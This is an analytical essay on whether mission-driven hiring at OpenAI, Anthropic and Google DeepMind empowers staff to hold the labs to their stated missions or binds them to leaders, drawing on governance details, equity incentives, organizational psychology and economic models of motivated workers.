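# Mission-driven hiring at AI labs: does shared purpose let staff hold a lab to its word, or tie them to its leaders?

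## The question and the three labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each has a mission, a purpose it publicly says it exists to serve, distinct from its products or profits. The wording differs, but all three labs say roughly that advanced AI should arrive safely and benefit everyone. All three have used that promise to recruit staff, a practice known as mission-driven hiring.

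Mission-driven hiring could strengthen either staff or management, and it is hard to say in advance which. Someone who joined for the mission has grounds to object when the company appears to depart from it, but also has a reason to go along. If they believe the lab is the best hope for safe AI, anything that keeps it ahead of less careful rivals can seem to serve the mission, even a hurried product launch or an unwelcome investor.

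Anthropic's published values could help staff hold the company to its word, but they could also tie staff to its leaders. The company calls its mission "the final arbiter in our decisions" in *Making AI systems you can rely on*, a page that ends with an invitation to join, and adds that "none of us are bystanders". An engineer worried about a release could quote those lines to a manager. The manager could respond by quoting the same paragraph, where Anthropic praises shared purpose because it lets people "act swiftly together".

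Staff have sometimes backed their leaders and sometimes challenged them. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. By October 2026 *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) was describing something close to an uprising, with elite researchers at OpenAI and other leading labs challenging executives and shaping company policy.

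### The three labs

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its stated mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no settled definition, but people usually mean AI that can match humans at most intellectual tasks.) According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and reorganized it in October 2025 as OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholder returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time, though it held only 26 percent of the shares at the reorganization. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and investors held the other 47 percent. The wording of the mission has changed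 over the years. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared the nonprofit's tax filings and found the phrase "safely benefits humanity" in the 2022 and 2023 versions but no mention of safety in the 2024 version. OpenAI still refers to safety elsewhere.

Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021. It is also a public benefit corporation, and its legal purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. When the company filed to go public, Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that two unusual shares determine who runs it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outside trustees, holds one share that elects a majority of the board. The co-founders jointly hold the other, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything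 else that shareholders decide. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after selling shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). In its prospectus, the company warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also acknowledged that people inside it share this worry.

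Google DeepMind is the oldest of the three and the only one with a corporate parent. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. Google DeepMind describes its staff as a team working to build the next generation of AI "safely and responsibly" and to make sure that AI benefits everyone. This language is close to the other two labs', but the legal position is different because Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation, and no foundation or trust with a duty to the mission picks its directors.

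### What hiring on a mission consists of

Mission-driven hiring starts when a lab publishes its purpose. People who find that purpose attractive are more likely to apply, so much of the sorting happens before any interviews.

A lab can screen applicants for belief in its mission. Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that in 2026, with a stock-market listing approaching, Anthropic was asking candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly expressed concern that AI workers were putting money ahead of the mission. It is unclear how much the answer reveals, because candidates give up nothing by describing a hypothetical sacrifice, and well-prepared ones will know what to say. Someone who joined in 2021, when the shares might well have ended up worthless, gave better evidence of belief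 by taking the job.

The last element is what the lab gets in return. A person who cares whether the work succeeds may accept less pay than a competitor offers, or work harder for the same pay. Curi reported that competition for researchers in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, so "less" may still be a great deal of money. The difference can still matter to the employee. Someone who turned down a higher offer because of what a lab promised has, in a sense, paid for that promise and may feel entitled to see it kept.

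### Loyal to what, and entitled to what

"Loyalty to the mission" can mean attachment to the cause (AI that goes well for humanity), to the organization, or to the person who leads it. Working hard for the lab ordinarily serves all three, so the differences matter only when something goes wrong. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in 2026 and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, which looks like loyalty to the cause over the organization. Several colleagues endorsed Coxon's concerns but kept their jobs, so they presumably thought they could still serve both. The loyalties of OpenAI's employees in November 2023 are harder to identify. They said they were ready to follow Altman to Microsoft, which suggests they were not staying for the organization itself, but it doesn't show whether they were staying for Altman, the cause, their colleagues or their shares.

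The idea that a mission gives staff "standing" to hold a lab to its word is similarly ambiguous, because standing can be moral or legal. Moral standing is a recognized right to object, based on the promise the firm made when the person joined. Anthropic comes close to granting it in writing when it says that nobody there is a bystander, but leaders can stop recognizing that right. Legal standing is the right to have a court hear a claim that a promise or duty was broken. It does not depend on anyone's goodwill, but employees have much less of it.

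Anthropic tells staff to put the mission first, but its legal duty is weaker than that. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling stock to the public, says the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its public benefit purpose. Anthropic's earlier account, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, says the public benefit form gives the board "legal latitude" to consider wider effects when it decides, for example, whether to deploy a system. That latitude generally lets the board release a system as well as hold it back.

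Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law also limits who can sue over how directors strike that balance. Only shareholders can, and only if they own enough stock, alone or together. In a listed company, the threshold is 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Now that Anthropic is listed, quite a few of its employees probably meet it. But they would be suing as shareholders, because the promise that drew them to the company would not by itself let them sue.

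The outsiders with the most obvious legal leverage over OpenAI are the attorneys general of Delaware and California. OpenAI left its nonprofit in control after talks with them, and they reached an agreement with the company in October 2025. Such agreements can change, and one observer told Fortune (2026) that it would be no surprise if OpenAI asked to modify this one should the company's structure get in the way of a stock-market listing. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability whom Gioino quoted, also argued that it will be hard to hold boards to a commitment to safety when the word "safely" is missing from their mission.

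Anthropic has given its staff one formal power that the other labs have not advertised. Employees other than the co-founders receive a special class of stock, Class E, which has no economic value and carries votes only on a limited set of matters. Before Anthropic filed for its IPO, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) carried a report that these shares would serve as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If that reading is right, the staff vote is an odd way to hold leaders to a promise, because it lets employees join the founders against the body the company set up to protect its balance of duties. Employees could refuse to join them, which gives them some leverage,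 but they have no comparable way to side with the trust against the founders.

### Five questions for every conflict

The same belief can lead staff to protest or to acquiesce, so a single episode settles little. Comparing episodes helps if we ask the same questions about each.

1. What did staff say the mission required? People who share a mission can disagree about what follows from it. Anthropic's founders, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), believed that the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technical development and commercialization. To someone who accepts this, a fast release is part of the mission. To someone who doesn't, it may be a betrayal.

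2. Did they act with or against their leaders? Support counts as action too, and sometimes the leaders are themselves divided, as when a board dismisses a chief executive.

3. What did it cost them? Resigning and giving up stock is stronger evidence of conviction than signing a letter alongside hundreds of colleagues, when the company could hardly dismiss everyone who signed.

4. What changed? A company can answer an objection with a meeting, a statement or a reversal, and only the last is easy to verify. Curi gives an example of the kind of change to look for: some researchers had publicly criticized a political group that campaigns for the AI industry, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned further donation to it of $25 million.

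5. What else could explain it? Staff may have acted for reasons that have little to do with the mission, and leaders may have changed course for reasons that have little to do with staff. On the second point, people close to the companies told Curi that executives were also adapting to a political backlash against AI and to closer scrutiny of safety incidents.

### Money and scarcity

The most obvious rival explanation for what staff do is that they own part of the company. Labs pay people partly in equity, meaning shares or options to buy them. Equity normally vests, so employees earn it in installments and forfeit the rest if they quit early. Even with vested shares, staff at a private company usually can't sell until it arranges a sale to outside investors or lists on a stock exchange. After a listing, a "lock-up" period commonly bars insiders from selling most of their shares for some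 months.

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held a combined $232 billion in equity when the company listed (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is about $44 million each, consistent with the figure of more than $40 million for the average employee in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). Holdings varied widely, and at least 400 early hires stood to have $100 million or more.

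Wealth of this kind can keep people quiet until they can sell it. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) put the stock at $111.50 when trading opened and $88.30 at the close the next day. That fall of about a fifth would take more than $8 million off a locked-up holding worth $40 million at the opening price. An insider who published a damaging criticism of the company would be risking some of their own money and some of their colleagues'. Once people can sell, the incentive reverses, because a rich former employee can say almost anything without worrying about money. As a rough test, if equity is the main reason staff stay loyal, they should back whoever protects the share price before they sell, and departures and criticism should increase afterwards. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised this prospect on the day of the listing.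 It is too early to know whether this will happen, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

Money and mission sometimes favor the same choice, which makes the test even less precise. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth about $112 billion at the offering price, and charities hope that many employees will donate too. Someone who plans to spend the money on global health or animal welfare can do good by defending the share price. The people with the most equity also tend to be early hires, who joined when the company had little to offer except its purpose, so the wealthiest staff are often the strongest believers. Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because its staff receive stock in Alphabet, which has many other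 businesses, so a dispute inside the lab affects the value of their stock much less.

Scarcity is a rival explanation, less for why staff object than for why anyone listens. Curi reported that the best researchers are in extremely short supply, which gives them enormous leverage over their employers, along with favorable vesting schedules and unusual freedom to post their opinions online. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep top research talent. A brilliant researcher with no interest in the mission would have the same leverage, but might use it to ask for more computing power or a bigger team. The mission may influence what researchers demand. One could separate the two effects by checking whether objections succeed when they come from people who believe just as strongly but are easier to replace, such as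 policy staff and junior engineers. Companies also set limits on the leverage of scarce researchers. The day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI announced that it had fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

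## Research on staff identification and broken ideological promises

Zookeepers compete for poorly paid jobs and own no valuable shares, so neither money nor a shortage of zookeepers explains how they treat their employers. Many accept hardship for their zoo's mission, and those with a strong sense of calling also judge the zoo more strictly. Two ideas from organizational psychology help explain why the same people do both. Identification is how people define themselves through an employer, and the psychological contract is what they believe the employer owes them.

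### Identifying with an employer

Organizational identification is the degree to which people define themselves by their membership of an organization and feel its successes and failures as their own. Ashforth and Mael (1989), in *Social identity theory and the organization*, helped make it a standard topic in management research. They started from the theory that people draw part of their identity from the groups they belong to. They argued that people identify more readily with a group that is distinctive and prestigious and has visible rivals, a description that fits all the leading AI labs. They expected identification to make people act in keeping with the group's identity and support the institutions that embody it.

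*Identification in Organizations* (Ashforth, Harrison and Corley, 2008) distinguishes identification from commitment. A committed employee has a positive attitude toward the organization but remains separate from it, and could feel the same way about another employer. Someone who identifies with an organization feels its successes and failures as their own. When the press attacked the Port Authority's reputation as a humane organization, for example, its employees felt angry and disappointed. An AI researcher who identifies with a lab may likewise take criticism of its safety record personally, which could make them want to fix the problem or dismiss the critic.

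In *Alumni and their alma mater* (1992), Mael and Ashforth went on to study 297 graduates of a religious men's college. Researchers still use the six-item scale they developed. People mark how far they agree with each item, typically on a scale from one to five or one to seven. One item is "When I talk about my organization, I usually say 'we' rather than 'they'" (quoted by Lauzier and Durand, 2026, in *Examination of the reliability and validity of a French adaptation*). Another is "When someone criticizes my company, it feels like a personal insult" (as it appears in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Cheating Behavior*).

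Neither item mentions what the organization is for. An engineer who cares intensely about AI safety but regards the lab as a means to it could get a low score, while a colleague who simply enjoys the prestige could get a high one. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Identification with the Country Scale* points out that researchers have applied the same scale to nations, religious groups and store brands, so in principle a lab's staff could answer it twice, once about the company and once about the cause. Ashforth and Mael came to think that their original article had concentrated too much on the organization. In *Back to the Future* (2024), they wrote that other targets of identification, such as a team or a profession, "often matter even more".

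### Wrongdoing on the employer's behalf

Employers have good reasons to want staff who identify with them. *Where there is light, there is dark* (Conroy, Henle and colleagues, 2017) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which identification correlated at 0.41 with desirable attitudes and 0.29 with desirable behavior. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. The review itself is about the harm that strong identification can do, including unethical behavior, resistance to change and conflict between colleagues.

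In the extreme case, which psychologists call over-identification, people rely almost entirely on belonging to the organization to meet their needs. They may suppress their own disagreement, overwork and support unethical conduct. Ashforth and colleagues add that they may trust other members automatically and see less need to intervene when something looks wrong. For example, even an engineer at an AI lab who disapproves of cutting corners might find it hard to believe that colleagues would do it. On noticing a worrying test result before a release, the engineer might then assume that the safety team must have dealt with it.

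Some employees go further and actively do wrong. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, studied unethical pro-organizational behavior, meaning unethical acts that might benefit the employer, such as hiding a product's faults from customers. In two field studies, people who identified strongly with their organization were more likely to act this way if they also believed strongly in returning favors. The researchers suggested that these employees might expect a later reward, which makes their loyalty look less selfless.

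In *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*, Umphress and Bingham proposed that identification can lead employees to act unethically through "neutralization", in which people overlook the moral content of what they are doing. A mission could make neutralization easier because it gives people a respectable reason for almost anything that helps the organization, and leaders can supply such reasons too. Bingham's example of the danger was Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. BYU News quotes him calling it a "high-mission, strong-values organization".

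The average effect is small, however. Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*, pooled 31 samples with 8,861 participants and found a correlation of 0.188 between identification and this kind of behavior (95 percent confidence interval 0.125 to 0.251). Identification therefore accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation between people, so knowing how strongly someone identifies with an employer does little to predict whether that person would lie for it.

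Self-interest seems to matter more than the wish to help an employer. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024) pooled the behavior's correlations with two sets of characteristics, one that should matter if people mainly want to help their employer and another that should matter if they mainly want to help themselves. The average correlation was 0.09 for the first set and 0.33 for the second. So if employees at a lab conceal a problem, it is reasonable to suspect their equity as a motive at least as much as their devotion. The two motives can be hard to tell apart from outside, because people who do wrong for their employer are often helpful colleagues. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unethical pro-organizational behavior and actors’ work attitudes, behaviors, and performance*, found a correlation of 0.226 between such acts and voluntary help beyond what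 the job requires (organizational citizenship behavior).

### When the employer promises a cause

Identification describes an employee's attachment but not what the employee expects in return. Denise Rousseau's work from 1989 onward gave researchers a way to study those expectations through the psychological contract, which is what an employee believes they and their employer owe each other, whether or not anyone has written it down. Because the contract is a belief, a manager can break it without knowing it exists. Breach is the employee's judgment that the employer has failed to deliver what it promised, so two colleagues can hear the same promise and disagree about whether the company has kept it.

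For years, researchers focused on promises about pay and conditions, and on longer-term promises such as job security and support. Employees who think their employer has broken such promises tend to retaliate by working less, withdrawing or behaving badly.

Thompson and Bunderson (2003), in *Violations of principle*, argued that the exchange between employer and employee could also include "ideological currency". The employer contributes a credible commitment to a cause, and the employee helps the organization pursue it. The result is an ideological psychological contract, in which the employer's obligations include faithfully pursuing the cause. A journalist, for instance, may believe that a newspaper owes its staff both a salary and a serious effort to hold the powerful to account.

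Suppose a researcher turns down a better offer because a lab has promised to put safety ahead of speed, and the lab then rushes out a model. The researcher still has the job, the salary and probably more valuable equity, and any harm falls on the public. The researcher may still feel a breach, because the promise was meant to benefit people outside the lab and treating the researcher well doesn't fulfil it. The researcher also took the job partly to be someone who makes AI safer, and it is harder to see oneself that way after helping with the release. Thompson and Bunderson described breach of this kind as a threat to a person's self-concept.

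Slacking off would punish the employer but also harm the cause, so they predicted that an employee who feels an ideological breach may instead stay and try harder to put things right. The employee might object to management, or might make up for the employer's failure through their own work without confronting anyone.

### Sacrifice and stricter standards among zookeepers

Bunderson and Thompson (2009) describe both sides of such a bargain in *The call of the wild*. They interviewed zookeepers in the United States, used the interviews to form hypotheses about how a sense of calling affects people, and tested these in a survey of keepers. According to Longreads, interviewees repeatedly used phrases like "I knew this is what I was meant to do" and often traced the feeling to early childhood. They also felt a moral obligation to the animals and to the zoos' conservation work.

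Zookeepers with a calling found more meaning in their work and were more willing to give up pay, comfort and personal time for it, but they also held their zoo to a higher standard. The employees a zoo could most easily underpay were therefore also likely to be among those who would judge it most strictly. In its account of the study, BYU News extends the point to any organization with strong values.

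The study is good evidence that people who sacrifice for their work can also judge their employer strictly, but they can do so without stopping the employer from doing something. A keeper who regards the work as a duty has trouble threatening to leave, the most obvious threat, because the animals would still need care. A safety researcher who thinks a replacement would be less careful is in much the same position. The researcher may be right, but a manager who knows the researcher thinks this has less reason to worry about a resignation. An important difference is that a rival lab may offer lab staff the same cause at higher pay.

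Keeping an ideological promise can also strengthen an employer's hold on its staff. Bal and Vink (2011), in *Ideological currency in psychological contracts*, studied middle managers in Dutch education. How fully employers kept their ideological promises helped to explain how much the managers felt they owed in return, even after the researchers accounted for other kinds of promise. A lab that visibly keeps some of its safety promises may therefore earn goodwill that helps it in a later dispute.

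### A direct test in a hospital

Deng, Coyle-Shapiro and colleagues (2023), in *Serving the cause when my organization does not*, tested what happens after an ideological breach. They surveyed doctors and nurses at a large public hospital in China that said on its website that it put life and social responsibilities first. Staff filled in three questionnaires, three to four weeks apart, and their supervisors rated their behavior at the end. Of the 771 people who received the first questionnaire, 362 were in the final sample, along with 129 supervisors.

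The researchers expected that someone who thinks the hospital has abandoned its cause would brood about it, seek relief by thinking about their own values, and then act on those values. In the first questionnaire, they asked whether the hospital had failed to deliver on its ideals. In the second, they measured brooding with statements such as "I couldn't stop thinking about my hospital's breach of medical ideology". In the third, they asked how much people had been thinking about their professional values.

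The researchers found clear evidence for the first link, between perceived breach and brooding. On five-point scales, each extra point of perceived breach went with 0.30 of a point more brooding, after they controlled for broken promises about pay and support. Identification with the medical profession, not with the hospital, made a difference. The increase was 0.47 among people who identified strongly with their profession and 0.19 among those who identified weakly. In an earlier study of doctors, *How work ideologies shape the psychological contracts of professional employees*, Bunderson (2001) similarly argued that their response to a breach depends on whether the employer has failed them as professionals or in its administrative role. AI researchers who think of safety as part of their profession may find a broken promise about it especially hard to forget.

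The rest of the chain was weak. For people who identified strongly with their profession, an extra point of perceived breach predicted, by this route, only 0.005 of a point more voluntary service to patients and 0.008 of a point more effort to improve their skills. The simple correlation between breach and each of these behaviors was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2014 and 2018 in which ideological breach also went with more effort, so the idea has some support beyond this hospital. But their own results are much better evidence that people dwell on a breach than that it changes what they do. The results also come from a hospital where few people reported much of a breach (the average answer was 1.65 out of 5).

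The kind of behavior measured matters even more than the size of the effects in judging whether staff will hold an employer to its word. Supervisors reported whether people stayed after hours to treat patients, came in on days off or read professional journals. None of these involves challenging the hospital. If the theory is right, an employer that neglects its cause may get extra unpaid work from the people it has disappointed. At an AI lab, the equivalent would be an employee who thinks a release is premature and spends the weekend running more safety tests. The tests might protect the public, but they would also help the release go ahead on time.

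A purely ideological grievance is also hard to isolate in the hospital data. People who thought the hospital had broken its ideological promises were also more likely to think it had shortchanged them on pay (a correlation of 0.37) and support (0.40). Statistical tests favored treating these as separate judgments, but they often occur together. Someone at a lab who complains about the mission may also have lost a promotion, and the complaint could still be correct.

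### When strong identifiers object

In *On Being Both With Us and Against Us*, the social psychologist Dominic Packer (2008) sought to explain why people who identify strongly with a group sometimes defy it. He accepted that they usually conform, but he distinguished two kinds of nonconformity that researchers had tended to treat as one. People dissent when they challenge a norm, or shared way of behaving, because they want the group to change it, and they disengage when they distance themselves from the group. His normative conflict model predicts that strong identifiers will dissent when they see a conflict between a group norm and another standard that matters to them, especially when they think the norm is harming the group.

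Packer and Alison Chasteen tested the model in four studies published in 2010. In the first, people recalled disagreements within groups they belonged to, and strong identifiers said that they had spoken up for the good of the group. Such memories may be flattering, so the experiments are more persuasive. In these, some participants thought about how a norm could harm their group and others about how it could harm individuals. Strong identifiers became willing to dissent only when they thought about harm to the group.

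Whether loyal staff at an AI lab object to a reckless release depends on what they count as harm to the lab. Staff who think of the lab as a business would see no harm to it in a release that endangered the public but made the company richer and more famous. If the lab exists to benefit humanity, however, endangering the public is a failure by its own standard, and loyal staff have a reason to object. Leaders can prevent that objection by convincing staff that the release serves the mission. The conflict then disappears, and the model predicts that those who identify most strongly with the lab will conform.

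Loyal members' willingness to dissent also depends on their frame of mind. *The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions* reports two experiments in which strong identifiers were more willing than weak identifiers to dissent from their group's norms when in a state of mind that favors long-term goals over immediate ones. The researchers' explanation is that a loyal member wants the group to be stable now and better later, and that these aims compete. If that holds at work, loyal staff are more likely to object in a discussion of company policy months before a product launch than in the days just before it.

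Dahling and Gutworth (2017) applied the model to the workplace in *Loyal rebels*, a study of "constructive deviance", which means breaking an organization's rules to help it. Working adults who identified strongly with their organization reported more constructive deviance only when a conflict over norms had caused them real psychological discomfort. Disagreeing with a policy in the abstract was apparently not enough. In a partial parallel, the hospital study found that a perceived breach was more closely tied to brooding among people who identified strongly with their profession, but it did not measure rule-breaking.

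Trust in leaders may keep this discomfort from arising. *The double-edged sword effect of ethical leadership on constructive deviance* measured normative conflict by asking, for example, whether people thought their company had to work differently before it could fulfill its promise. Employees who considered their leaders ethical identified more strongly with the organization (a correlation of 0.55) and saw less conflict between its practices and their own standards (−0.41). We can't tell from these correlations whether employees saw less conflict because ethical leaders give them less to object to or because employees who trust a leader stop looking for problems.

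Rivalry between groups affects which objections people are willing to make. In *Social Identity and Dissent*, a set of experiments with left- and right-leaning Israelis, people who identified strongly with their side were more willing to depart from its norms when doing so also meant opposing the other side's. Participants, particularly strong identifiers, imposed heavier sanctions on departures that brought someone closer to the other side. AI labs also define themselves against one another, though companies are different from political camps. An Anthropic employee might find it easier to tell colleagues that the company is becoming too much like OpenAI than to tell them that OpenAI has a better policy.

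Even a loyal objector can expect suspicion. Groups often vilify people who break with their norms as traitors or dismiss them as uncommitted, according to *Redefining Loyalty* (2026), which set out to compare how dissenters see their own loyalty with how others judge it. Outsiders can also find it hard to apply Packer's distinction between dissent and disengagement. For example, Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned and then attacked the company's safety practices, both left the group and tried to change it.

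### Limits of the survey evidence

Most of this research relies on self-reports, and some of the behavior is hard to admit. Someone who has lied for an employer may lie about that too, or may have come to think of it as ordinary discretion. Deng and colleagues used supervisors' ratings, which avoid this problem, but a supervisor sees extra shifts more easily than private doubts and may not regard an objection as constructive.

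Participants who say in an experiment that they would challenge a norm also aren't risking their jobs, their friendships, or millions of dollars in unvested stock. And Packer mostly studies how individuals decide to speak up before any movement exists. The results may not carry over to a letter that hundreds of colleagues have already signed, when staying silent may be more uncomfortable than signing.

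Surveys of employees leave out the people who have already quit. At the Chinese hospital, those in the final sample had worked for an average of nearly ten years, so anyone who found the hospital's conduct intolerable had had plenty of time to leave. More than half of those who received the first questionnaire were also missing from the final sample, for various reasons. A study like this can show how people who stay cope with a breach, but not how many leave because of one. At AI labs, where staff can move to a competitor or start their own company, the people who leave may well be those who felt the breach most.

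These surveys also don't show where the devotion came from. A keeper who has wanted to work with animals since childhood had that feeling before joining the zoo, but other employees acquire a sense of mission on the job, from colleagues and managers who talk about it every day. The difference matters when leaders change course, because employees who learned their views about AI safety at work may revise them when the company does. Those who arrived with firm views have a standard independent of the company.

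## The economics of hiring people who share the mission

Economists who study mission-driven work usually start with employees who already care about a cause when they apply, and ask what that commitment is worth to the employer. Besley and Ghatak built an influential model of this in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2004; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2005). They mostly discuss schools, charities and public agencies, but they also mention the Body Shop, a for-profit company that opposed animal testing. In their terms, a motivated agent is a worker who gains something beyond pay from the mission's success, and mission matching is the sorting of such workers into organizations whose mission they share. The model helps explain why a lab would want to hire people who believe in its mission, and when it would profit from disappointing them.

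### What belief is worth to an employer

The model has one employer and one worker. A project either succeeds or fails, and the worker's effort, e, is the probability of success. Effort lowers the worker's payoff by e²/2, so each extra bit is harder than the last. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. A worker who shares the mission also gets a benefit from success, θ (theta), which costs the employer nothing.

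A worker who puts in effort e expects a gain of e(b + θ), where b is the bonus and θ measures belief in the mission, but bears a burden of e²/2. Extra effort raises the gain at a rate of b + θ and the burden at a rate of e, so the worker chooses e = b + θ. Belief therefore motivates the worker exactly as much as a bonus of the same size.

Success is worth π to the employer before it pays the bonus. Leaving aside the fixed wage, its expected profit is e(π − b), which equals (b + θ)(π − b) because the worker chooses e = b + θ. A bigger bonus makes success more likely but leaves the employer less of the proceeds. Profit is highest at b = (π − θ)/2, so the employer pays a smaller bonus to a worker who believes more strongly in the mission, and none if θ is larger than π. The formula applies when the fixed wage is as low as it can go and the worker has no outside offer good enough to force the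 bonus up.

For illustration, suppose that π is 0.8, θ is 0.4 and the fixed wage is zero. The table shows what happens if the worker then stops believing in the mission.

| Situation | Bonus | Effort | Employer's profit | Worker's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker believes in the mission | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Belief gone, old bonus | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Belief gone, best new bonus | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

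(Besley and Ghatak require π and θ to add up to less than 1, which keeps effort from exceeding 1. These numbers break that rule, but effort never rises above 0.6, so the arithmetic still works.)

If its staff stop believing in the mission, this employer's profit falls from 0.36 to 0.16, even after it adjusts the bonus. That loss of 0.20 works like a fine for breaking the promise, but an employer who cared only about profit would still abandon the mission for a one-time payment of more than 0.20 from an investor. If abandoning it instead made each success more valuable, π would have to rise from 0.8 to more than 1.2 to make up for the loss, because profit depends on the sum of π and θ.

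The employer can avoid the fine by persuading staff that nothing has changed. A worker who still expects the mission benefit will keep putting in 0.6 of effort for a bonus of 0.2. The employer then saves the whole 0.20 and keeps whatever it gained from the change, so even a tiny gain makes abandoning the mission profitable. The worker's effort costs 0.18 but brings only 0.12 in expected bonuses, so if the mission benefit is an illusion, the worker would have been better off doing nothing.

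Besley and Ghatak do not model deception, and they assume that employers and workers can see each other's preferences perfectly. But in their formula, effort depends on what the worker expects, which can be wrong. A zookeeper can usually see whether the animals are healthy. An AI researcher may have to wait years to learn whether a release made the world safer, and may rely on the lab leaders' assessment until then.

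### Why matched organizations resist a change of mission

In the model, a firm with no mission adopts any change that raises π. A mission-driven organization adopts a change only if it raises π + θ, so it may reject a financially sound one. Besley and Ghatak use this to explain why people often see public bureaucracies as conservative. Staff don't have to protest, because managers drop a change if they expect it would make staff lose heart and do less. Leaders of a lab whose staff believe in its mission would similarly have a selfish reason to keep their promises.

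A lab's reason to keep its word is then only as strong as its staff's tendency to work less when disappointed. The study of the Chinese hospital found no such tendency in extra work for patients. If a lab's disappointed researchers carry on as before, the lab loses none of their effort by breaking its word.

Turnover can also weaken staff resistance to a change of mission. Besley and Ghatak expect morale and productivity to fall after such a change, then recover as the organization fills with people who prefer the new mission. They quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson's observation that one way to change an organization is to get it to recruit professionals with the right values. A lab that doubles its staff every year or two could change in this way without dismissing anyone.

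In the model, it also matters whether the mission is enforceable. In one version, the mission is a point on a line, such as how religious a school's curriculum should be, and the employer and the worker each have an ideal point. If they can write the mission into a binding contract, the employer does best by choosing the midpoint. Moving slightly toward the worker's ideal hardly hurts the employer, and it makes the worker more productive. If they can't write a binding contract, the employer hires the worker and then chooses its own ideal.

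AI labs are closer to the second case, because employees generally can't sue if a lab departs from its mission. Besley and Ghatak suggest that an employer can reassure staff by becoming a nonprofit or having trustees safeguard the mission. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust both fit that description. Such bodies may restrain leaders, but they also help with recruitment if applicants expect them to overrule leaders when necessary, even if they never do.

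### Do believers work harder?

The effect of a mission is hard to measure inside real organizations because people choose where to work. Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, avoided this problem by assigning people to causes at random. They surveyed students at their college about their politics before the 2012 US presidential election. A few weeks later, 207 students came to a laboratory and spent 15 minutes addressing and stuffing campaign letters for either Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. Everyone received $20, and some also earned 50 cents or a dollar for each letter they completed.

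Students who worked for their own side completed an average of 15.6 letters, 72 percent more than the 9.1 completed by those who worked for the other side. About a third of the mismatched students produced nothing. Paying by the letter raised output by 86 percent among mismatched students, from 6.3 letters to 11.8, but by only 13 percent among matched students, from 14.7 to 16.6. This fits the model's assumption that money can substitute for belief, though here it didn't fully close the gap.

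The 72 percent figure overstates what an employer gains from belief, because it compares supporters with opponents. Carpenter and Gong therefore looked separately at students with weak preferences. To identify them, they offered each student a chance at $100 to share with a campaign. Compared with students who gave nothing to either candidate, matched students produced 27 percent more and mismatched students 43 percent less. The researchers are more cautious about this comparison because they could not assign indifference at random.

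A company thinking of changing its mission should give more weight to the 43 percent. In the worked example, the worker only stopped caring, but an employee who decides that the company is doing harm may dislike its success. The original model doesn't allow θ to be negative. If it did, and θ fell to −0.2, the employer's maximum profit would be 0.09, well below the 0.16 it could earn with an indifferent worker. A lab would then lose more from staff who had come to see it as dangerous than from staff who had only lost their enthusiasm.

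Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *Pro-social missions and worker motivation*, Fehrler and Kosfeld (2014) let participants in a laboratory labor market choose their job's mission, and found that they worked no harder than a control group. Surprised, they ran a second experiment in which people could choose whether to take a job with their preferred mission. Roughly a third did so even when it cost them more than the alternative. According to Carpenter and Gong, who reviewed an earlier version of the study, effort rose significantly only when firms could screen for people motivated by the mission by offering less attractive pay.

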